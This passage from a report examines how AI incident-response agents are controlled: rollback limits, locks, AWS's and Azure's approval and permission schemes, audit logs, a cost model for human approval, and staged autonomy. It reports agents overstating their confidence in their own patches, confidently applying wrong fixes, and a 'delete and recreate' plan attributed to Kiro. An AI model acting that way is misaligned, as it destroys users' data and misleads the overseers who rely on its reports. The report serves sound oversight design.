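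Deleted data can be recovered only if a copy survives, and the copy may be out of date. Suppose an agent damages the orders table at 18:31 and the latest backup is from 18:00. Restoring the backup removes the damage, but it also removes every order that customers placed in between. Moving data aside before deleting it avoids this problem, but only if every deletion method does so. Railway's API deleted data without first moving it aside.

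Some effects reach people or companies outside the system. Once the pool limit is back at 200, the backlog starts to drain, and the shop sends confirmation emails and charges cards. Restoring the old configuration does not undo those emails or charges, so the shop can only compensate, for example by sending a correction or a refund. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interactions with the outside world and data held inside applications may need more than a simple undo.

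Undoing a repair can also erase other people's changes. Suppose the agent records the state at 18:31, a colleague raises the service's memory limit at 18:33, and the agent undoes its repair at 18:35 by restoring the saved state. The colleague's change disappears without any error message. To avoid this, the undo could reverse only the settings the agent changed, and only if they still have the values the agent gave them. This protects the colleague's change if it is independent of the repair, but not if the two are connected. If the colleague raised the memory limit because of the agent's larger connection pool, reversing only the pool would leave the higher limit with the smaller pool, a combination nobody chose.

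### Locks and rate limits

A lock prevents two responders from changing the same service at once. STRATUS uses a lock that lets only one agent write at a time, but it covers only STRATUS's own agents. An engineer typing commands, a deployment tool, or software that automatically adds copies of the service could still interfere. The shop would be better protected if the configuration store required the lock for every change. The shop would also need a way for the on-call engineer to take the lock from an agent.

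The lock in the pseudocode expires after 20 minutes so that a crashed program cannot block everyone else. But a slow program might resume after its lock has expired and complete an old change. Numbering the locks prevents this: if the agent holds lock 7 and an engineer later takes lock 8, the configuration store rejects any change that carries the number 7.

Locks don't stop a single agent from making too many changes, which is a concern with agents that retry. STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of AIOpsLab problems and at least five times on more than 30%. It took 152 steps to solve one problem. A team could allow two failed repairs per incident and then require an engineer to take over. It could also limit the share of capacity that automation may remove within an hour, which would help against failures like the automatic failover in AWS's October 2025 outage.

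Execution limits already exist for fixed runbooks. For example, AWS documents rate controls for automations that run on many targets. But a strict limit can slow down a correct repair, such as moving traffic away from a failed region, so different actions need different limits.

### Permissions and approvals in AWS and Azure

AWS and Microsoft both sell agents that can investigate incidents and change a customer's systems. Microsoft's is called Azure SRE Agent. AWS introduced its agent as AWS DevOps Agent but calls it AWS Ops Agent in its latest documentation. Until August 2026, the AWS agent could read a customer's resources but not change them.

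| | AWS DevOps Agent (AWS Ops Agent) | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on changes | A customer adds a role for changes and enables them | A customer chooses a run mode and grants permissions |
| Available changes | Operations on a list that AWS maintains | Any command in Azure's command-line tool |
| Approval | Required for every change | Required for Azure changes in Review mode, but not in Autonomous mode |
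| Limit on access | The role, narrowed to the approved operation | The permissions of the agent's own identity |
| Temporary extra access | None beyond the role | An administrator can lend their permissions for one operation |
| Forbidden despite approval | Deleting resources and some changes to permissions | Only what the available permissions do not allow |

#### AWS

AWS's *What's new* states that changes are disabled by default. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature soon after its release and quotes AWS's documentation at length. A customer first registers a role, which sets the most that the agent could ever do. When an engineer approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials with a second, much narrower policy for that operation and its target. The agent can do only what both allow:

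Permitted = role ∩ approved operation

The role can be very broad. AWS says its ready-made policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), is for making changes that an operator has approved, but the policy allows nearly everything except services that manage identities and credentials. The narrower credentials keep the agent from using access beyond the approved changes.

AWS also refuses certain operations even if the role allows them and an engineer approves. The agent cannot delete resources, change the boundaries that limit permissions, or pass a role to another service, which could indirectly give the agent extra access. A plan to "delete and recreate the environment", like the one attributed to Kiro, would therefore fail at the deletion.

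The list of supported operations can also block good repairs. In one test, Takayama removed a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent diagnosed the fault and proposed restoring the rule, but could not do so because AWS's list did not include that operation. In a second test, with a missing network route, the agent asked for approval, added the route and restored the application.

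These refusals apply to operations on AWS itself. According to AWS's *Document history*, the agent gained more actions in outside tools such as GitHub and PagerDuty in November 2026. Those actions depend on each connection's permissions. AWS also describes a setup where the agent passes its repair plan to Kiro, which edits the customer's code and pushes the changes to a repository. The customer's own code review and deployment checks then have to catch mistakes.

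In December 2026, AWS added documentation on running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it and rolling back its changes. AWS says the plans include steps to validate success and to revert a change if needed. ICTjournal's *AWS lance de nouveaux outils pour fiabiliser et sécuriser les agents IA* (2026) reports that AWS also announced Greenlight, a service intended to stop agents from exceeding their set limits.

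#### Azure

Microsoft's *Run modes* explains that Azure SRE Agent's run mode determines whether it asks for approval before acting, while its permissions determine which resources it can reach, and both must allow a change. Microsoft recommends starting in Review mode, in which the agent reads freely but waits for approval before changing anything in Azure. A customer can later move to Autonomous mode, or choose a read-only mode for agents that only monitor. Microsoft also offers approval policies for individual tools.

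The agent can run any command that a person could run in Azure's command-line tool, including one that grants roles to other users. Microsoft states that only the permissions of the agent's managed identity, the account it uses, constrain these actions. The agent could therefore have restored Takayama's firewall rule if its identity had permission. But if a customer grants too much access, no separate list of commands limits what the agent can do, and in Autonomous mode no one reviews the command either.

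If the agent's identity lacks a required permission, the agent can ask to use an administrator's permissions temporarily. Microsoft says this can happen even when an agent responds to an incident in Autonomous mode. The administrator sees a "Grant permissions" button instead of the "Approve action" button used for changes the agent already has permission to make. Afterwards, the agent returns to its own identity and, according to Microsoft, does not keep the administrator's permissions.

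Letting the agent borrow an administrator's access avoids giving it broad access permanently, but a tired administrator can then lift its read-only restriction with one click. The borrowed access may also be broader than the repair needs. Microsoft's example of the scope an administrator might see is Azure's whole management service, whereas AWS's temporary credentials specify the operation and its target.

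A team using Azure could come closer to AWS's arrangement by giving the agent a custom role that permits only the operations in the team's own catalogue. On either platform, the team would still have to supply some steps of the execution path, such as choosing how many copies of the checkout service to change first.

### Audit records

Engineers need an audit record to find out what a repair changed and reverse it, although the record cannot prevent a bad repair. For the checkout rollback, it should include the request, the state the program checked, the dry run's output, the approver's name, the permissions of the temporary key and the error rate after each group of copies changed. Without the state and the dry run's output, nobody could tell later whether the engineer overlooked the old certificate or was never shown it.

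AWS keeps two kinds of record. The agent's journal contains its reasoning and actions, and the agent cannot alter its entries, so text planted in a log cannot make it hide what it did. A separate service, CloudTrail, records who made each request, when and from which network address, and attributes each approval and change to the engineer who approved it. When an administrator lends permissions to Azure's agent, the result includes the administrator's name.

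Records can themselves create a security risk. AWS warns that CloudTrail stores unrecognised request fields exactly as sent, so a password in the wrong field would be readable in the log. Commands and system readings are better evidence of what happened than the journal's account of the agent's reasoning.

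## When should an action run without human approval?

Each catalogue entry in the pseudocode for the checkout rollback specifies whether an engineer has to approve the action. Approval stops some wrong actions but delays the right ones while customers wait, so whether to require it depends on the action.

### A decision rule

Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the proposed action is right.
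- *G* is the loss avoided by not waiting for approval, if the action is right.
- *H* is the harm the action does if it is wrong.
- *c* is the reviewer's catch rate.

Skipping approval saves *G* whenever the action is right, or *pG* on average. It costs *H* whenever the action is wrong and the reviewer would have rejected it, or (1 − *p*)*cH* on average. Wrong actions that the reviewer would have missed do the same harm either way, so they drop out. Skipping approval therefore pays when:

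*pG* > (1 − *p*)*cH*, or equivalently *p* > *cH* / (*G* + *cH*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the shop loses $500 a minute and approval takes ten minutes, so *G* is $5,000. Suppose also that the reviewer catches every error, so *c* is 1. If a wrong restart interrupts some payments and costs $2,000, the threshold for restarting is 2,000/7,000, or 0.29. If a wrong deletion destroys the orders table and costs $1,000,000, the threshold for deleting is 1,000,000/1,005,000, or 0.995. An agent that is right half the time should therefore restart the service without asking, but one that is right 99% of the time should still ask before deleting anything.

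Engineers used this kind of calculation long before language models. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares the expected value of assigning failure detection to a person versus a machine, based on how often each misses failures or raises false alarms and how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

The rule leaves out the reviewer's time and the correct actions that reviewers reject, both of which favour skipping approval. It also leaves out errors that build on each other, which favour keeping it. For example, an unnecessary restart might erase the logs that the agent needs for its next decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a formula for the cost per action:

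Cost = *k*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

Here *a* is the share of actions that run without review, *k* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and *β* measures how strongly errors compound. In one worked example, *h* is about a third of *k*, and reviewing about a fifth of the actions gives the lowest total cost. When *h* rises to 80% of *k*, the share to review rises to 92%. The formula assumes that review prevents all the harm, which real reviewers don't achieve.

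### When neither choice is safe

A careless reviewer lowers the threshold for acting without approval. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 100% to 20%, the threshold for the deletion drops from 0.995 to 0.976. The deletion is no safer than before, but there is less reason to wait for approval because the reviewer catches fewer mistakes.

A team therefore has to consider a third option, which is to withhold the action from the agent and leave the engineer to find and carry out the repair. Let *B* be the loss avoided when the agent supplies the right repair and an engineer approves it, compared with that third option. Then:

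- Value with approval = *pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*H*
- Value without approval = *p*(*B* + *G*) − (1 − *p*)*H*

The table uses the same invented figures, with *B* at $10,000 and *p* at 0.98.

| Action | Catch rate | Without approval | With approval | Withheld | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 20% | $14,660 | $9,768 | $0 | Run without approval |
| Deletion | 90% | −$5,300 | $7,800 | $0 | Require approval |
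| Deletion | 20% | −$5,300 | −$6,200 | $0 | Withhold |

In the last row, *p* is above the threshold, and skipping approval is $900 better than requiring it. But both options lose money compared with not letting the agent perform the deletion. A team that has never measured its catch rate can't tell whether the second or third row applies to it.

### Why diagnosis accuracy is not *p*

*KRCA* (2026) describes a diagnosis system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Over about six months, the system identified both the faulty service and the type of failure in 82% of 483 emergency incidents. That is a strong result, but it doesn't show how often a repair would be right. In the R2Act test, 39.5% of GLM's correct diagnoses led to an invalid repair plan. At that rate, only about half of Kuaishou's incidents would get both a correct diagnosis and a valid repair plan. Diagnostic accuracy can also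 underestimate repair success, since agents in SREGym repaired some of the faults they had misdiagnosed.

A record of repairs can be misleading if it combines different actions. An agent that succeeds in 990 of 1,000 restarts and 5 of 10 deletions has an overall success rate of 98.5%, even though half of its deletions failed. A team needs a separate record for each class of action, such as "restore an earlier configuration of the checkout service".

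### Why stated confidence is not *p* either

An agent can report how confident it is in each action, which would give a value of *p* for that case. *PACE-LM* (2023), for example, used GPT-4 to estimate confidence in the suspected causes of cloud incidents. The confidence that agents report is still often far too high.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks, then asked them to review the finished patches and estimate the chance that each was correct.

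| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also barely separated good patches from bad ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and the three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Asking the models to look for bugs before estimating made them less overconfident. It also seemed to help two of the three tell successes from failures, though those gains could be due to chance.

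Recalibration, which adjusts the estimates to fit past outcomes, nearly eliminated GPT's overconfidence. But GPT's estimates were so weakly related to success that the corrected estimates would be close to 35% for almost every task. A team would learn little more from them than from the success rate.

Agreement between models was no safer a basis for skipping human approval. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before any work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

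Confidence can be more informative in other kinds of work. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open models on research questions that took many web searches. Confidence in the final answer had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither confidence nor any other signal they tested exceeded 0.60, largely because agents often abandoned one line of search for another. They recommend starting again when final confidence is low. That is harmless for a research question, but not for a repair that has already changed a live service.

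Training can help too. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model according to how close its stated confidence *s* was to the outcome *Y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Reward = 1 − (*s* − *Y*)²

A model that states 90% confidence receives a reward of 0.99 if it succeeds and 0.19 if it fails. Its average reward is highest when it states its true chance of success. In a simulated household, this reward reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mainly learned which tasks it tended to fail. It was much less able to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which approval decisions require.

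A model's confidence could be even less reliable during incidents. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, so a correction based on routine incidents might fail on unusual ones. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that return noisy evidence, such as web search, made agents overconfident, and log searches may well do the same.

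*ARGUS* (2026), which describes a Kubernetes incident agent, reports that a prototype's confidence scores were unreliable and varied between runs of the same scenario. The developers replaced the scores with a label based on how many tool calls had succeeded and how many other sources supplied evidence. The label is consistent, but it measures how thorough the investigation was, not whether the repair is right.

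*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but not as a probability. A team could require approval when confidence is low, even for an action that normally runs without it, but high confidence is a poor reason to skip approval that an action normally needs.

### How many trials are enough

Even with no errors, a team needs about 600 trials to claim, at 95% confidence, that an action's success rate *p* is at least 0.995. If the true rate were 0.995, 598 trials in a row would succeed just under 5% of the time, because 0.995⁵⁹⁸ is just under 0.05. The "rule of three" gives nearly the same answer, since it puts the error rate probably below 3/*n* after *n* trials without an error. If one trial fails, the team needs about 950 trials in total.

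This table keeps *G* at $5,000 and *c* at 1.

| Harm if wrong | Threshold for *p* | Trials needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.29 | 3 |
| $20,000 | 0.80 | 14 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.995 | About 600 |
| $100,000,000 | 0.99995 | About 60,000 |

Commonly recommended trials fall far short of the larger numbers. SoftwareSeni's *What AI SRE Agents Actually Do in an Incident* suggests that most teams are confident enough to expand automation after 20 to 30 approved actions without harm. Thirty flawless trials support a success rate of about 90%, which is plenty for the restart but far too low for the deletion. Microsoft advises watching its agent for two to four weeks before letting it act alone. At 60 incidents a quarter, the shop would see about 18 in four weeks, spread over several kinds of repair.

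The success rate of approved actions also overstates how reliable the AI's proposals are, because the reviewer has already rejected some of the wrong ones. The record has to count those rejected proposals as failures.

Large companies can collect trials faster. Microsoft reports that more than 1,300 of its agents have mitigated over 35,000 incidents in its own services. But that averages only about 27 incidents per agent, so a record of 600 would have to combine many services. Combining them helps only if the services fail in similar ways.

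Trials can also come from replaying past incidents. *AI in SRE* describes how Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests a record of the repair, which the engineer confirms or corrects. An agent's answer counts as correct only if it matches the exact details of the repair, such as the program and version to roll back. These replays test the choice of repair without risk, but they can't show what the repair would do to the live system.

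Trials can't show that a rare, potentially catastrophic action is safe to run without approval. The shop might need to delete a table once a year, so 600 trials would take about 600 years. Running them faster on live data could be ruinous. If *p* were really 0.99, about six of the 600 deletions would be wrong, costing $6 million to save about $3 million in waiting time. A clean record also wouldn't account for a new danger, such as a backup that stopped working last week.

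Reducing *H* is usually easier. If the software moved the table aside for a week instead of deleting it, a mistake might cost $20,000. The team would then need 14 flawless trials instead of 600, provided the data is recoverable.

### The debate over autonomy

Some vendors and teams want agents to resolve incidents from start to finish. Cognition, whose agent got a perfect score on SREGym-Lite, already has customers that work partly this way. Rachleff and colleagues report that at Reducto, Cognition's agent Devin handles most engineering alerts first and often repairs medium-severity problems before paging anyone. Reducto's chief technology officer says engineers mostly no longer get paged. An AWS page describes a team in Amazon's advertising business that is experimenting with agents that take a diagnosis and ship a fix autonomously.

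Papapanagiotou and colleagues base their case partly on the rate of code changes, which they expect AI to quadruple at some organisations. They argue that people can't keep reviewing at that pace. Tired reviewers would approve almost everything, so approval would add delay but not much safety. However, the success stories come mainly from companies that sell agents, and they don't include a count of wrong repairs.

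Others let agents act only within set limits. Google's AI Operator, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, repairs minor incidents on its own but needs approval for critical operations. Honeycomb (2026), which sells monitoring software, describes its new agents in similar terms. Pan (2026), in *Let the agent answer the page first*, argues that companies often ban agents from incident response after hearing that an automated repair took down production. Pan considers this a mistake because such stories concern the highest level of autonomy and have little bearing on an agent that only gathers evidence.

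A third group has people decide on every change. AWS tells customers of its incident agent that "nothing runs until you approve", and Somarouthu's team leaves the decision to the on-call engineer. Palcuie also thinks that models can't yet replace human judgment in incident response. An article from CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, reports similar views from senior engineers who met in Bengaluru. They described agents that "confidently fix the wrong thing", and the article rules out fully autonomous operations in 2026. But it warns that reviewers can miss plausible mistakes, which weakens the case for relying on approval.

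#### Does waiting do more harm?

The main objection to requiring approval for every action is that users suffer during the wait. A third of the shop's payments fail until someone restores the configuration, and at night an engineer may need several minutes just to wake up and log in. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that when actions must happen faster than a competent person could review them, a person can't approve each one. The choice is then between automating them within limits and not automating them.

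Defenders of human approval reply that speed helps only if the repair is right. *The Abstention Protocol* (2026) describes a diagnosis system for large data-centre networks that stops automated repairs when the evidence is too weak and sends engineers a summary instead. Operators said that a confident but wrong diagnosis takes them 20 minutes to disprove. In internal reviews, abstaining reduced wrongly triggered repairs by more than 80%. That figure does not account for the harm from holding back correct repairs, so it does not show whether abstaining is better overall.

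Teams can also remove much of the delay while keeping approval. Google reduced the time to mitigation by 10% just by giving engineers a likely cause, and by about 44% for incidents covered by its automated investigation dashboards. People still decided on the repair in both cases. If the agent prepared everything in advance and approval took one minute instead of ten, *G* would fall to $500, and the threshold for the restart would rise from 0.29 to 0.80.

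These positions often concern different actions, so they conflict less than they first appear to. With a *G* of $5,000, even a mediocre agent should restart a service at once, and hardly any agent should delete the orders. The disagreement is greatest over actions in between, such as rolling back a release, for which few teams have measured *p* or *H*.

### Expanding autonomy in stages

Google's scale has five levels. At level 0, people do everything. At level 1, software investigates, and people choose and carry out the repair. At level 2, the agent carries out a repair after a person approves it, and at level 3 it acts alone in well-defined situations. At level 4, it can plan a series of repairs and try another if the first fails. Agents that make changes start at level 2 and move up only for a particular kind of situation, after a statistically significant record of success, judged against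 repairs that human experts have verified.

Andrew Lee of NeuBird, which sells an incident agent, likewise says in KubeFM's *Trusting AI Agents in Production* (2026) that agents should earn trust on narrow, repeatable tasks. Products differ in how narrowly a team can grant that trust:

- **By incident plan.** Microsoft lets customers choose a mode for each response plan, so one switch can cover both restarts and deletions. New incident plans default to acting without approval, even though Microsoft recommends approval for production.
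- **By area of work.** Edge Delta sorts tools into six areas, each with its own level. A team can require approval for changes to monitoring and make deployments read-only.
- **By type of action and environment.** In the scheme from *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), an agent may change a development system freely, but needs approval in production. It may delete things in development with approval, and never in production.

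The last scheme comes closest to the decision rule because it separates actions by the harm they could do and allows for withholding them.

Engineers must also be able to withdraw autonomy easily. At Google, a separate program checks each request and sends it to a person if the risk is unusually high. For example, moving traffic away from a group of servers may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at peak load, when the other servers have no spare capacity. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent's actions or revokes level 3 everywhere. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, control returns to a person after repeated failed repairs, repeated refusals by the permission system, or a change that doesn't improve the original problem.

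For the shop's configuration rollbacks, the team could set rules like these in advance:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A sale is under way, or another deployment is in progress | Require approval for this rollback |
| The rollback does not reduce the error rate | Reverse it and call an engineer |
| Four of the last 20 rollbacks were wrong | Require approval for all rollbacks |
| A rollback loses data or changes another service | Stop all rollbacks by the agent until the team has investigated |
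| The model, its instructions or the checkout service changes substantially | Require approval until the agent passes a new set of replays |

The third rule assumes the team had accepted a 5% error rate. At that rate, four or more errors in 20 would occur less than 2% of the time, so they are good evidence that something has changed. For more harmful actions, one error should be enough.

The last rule is the hardest to follow, because developers release new models every few months and a team may never collect 600 trials with one model. Replays can restore part of the record quickly. The team could also keep sending a random one in ten rollbacks for approval after the agent starts acting alone. This would delay a few repairs, but it would keep engineers familiar with the decision in case they have to resume approving rollbacks.
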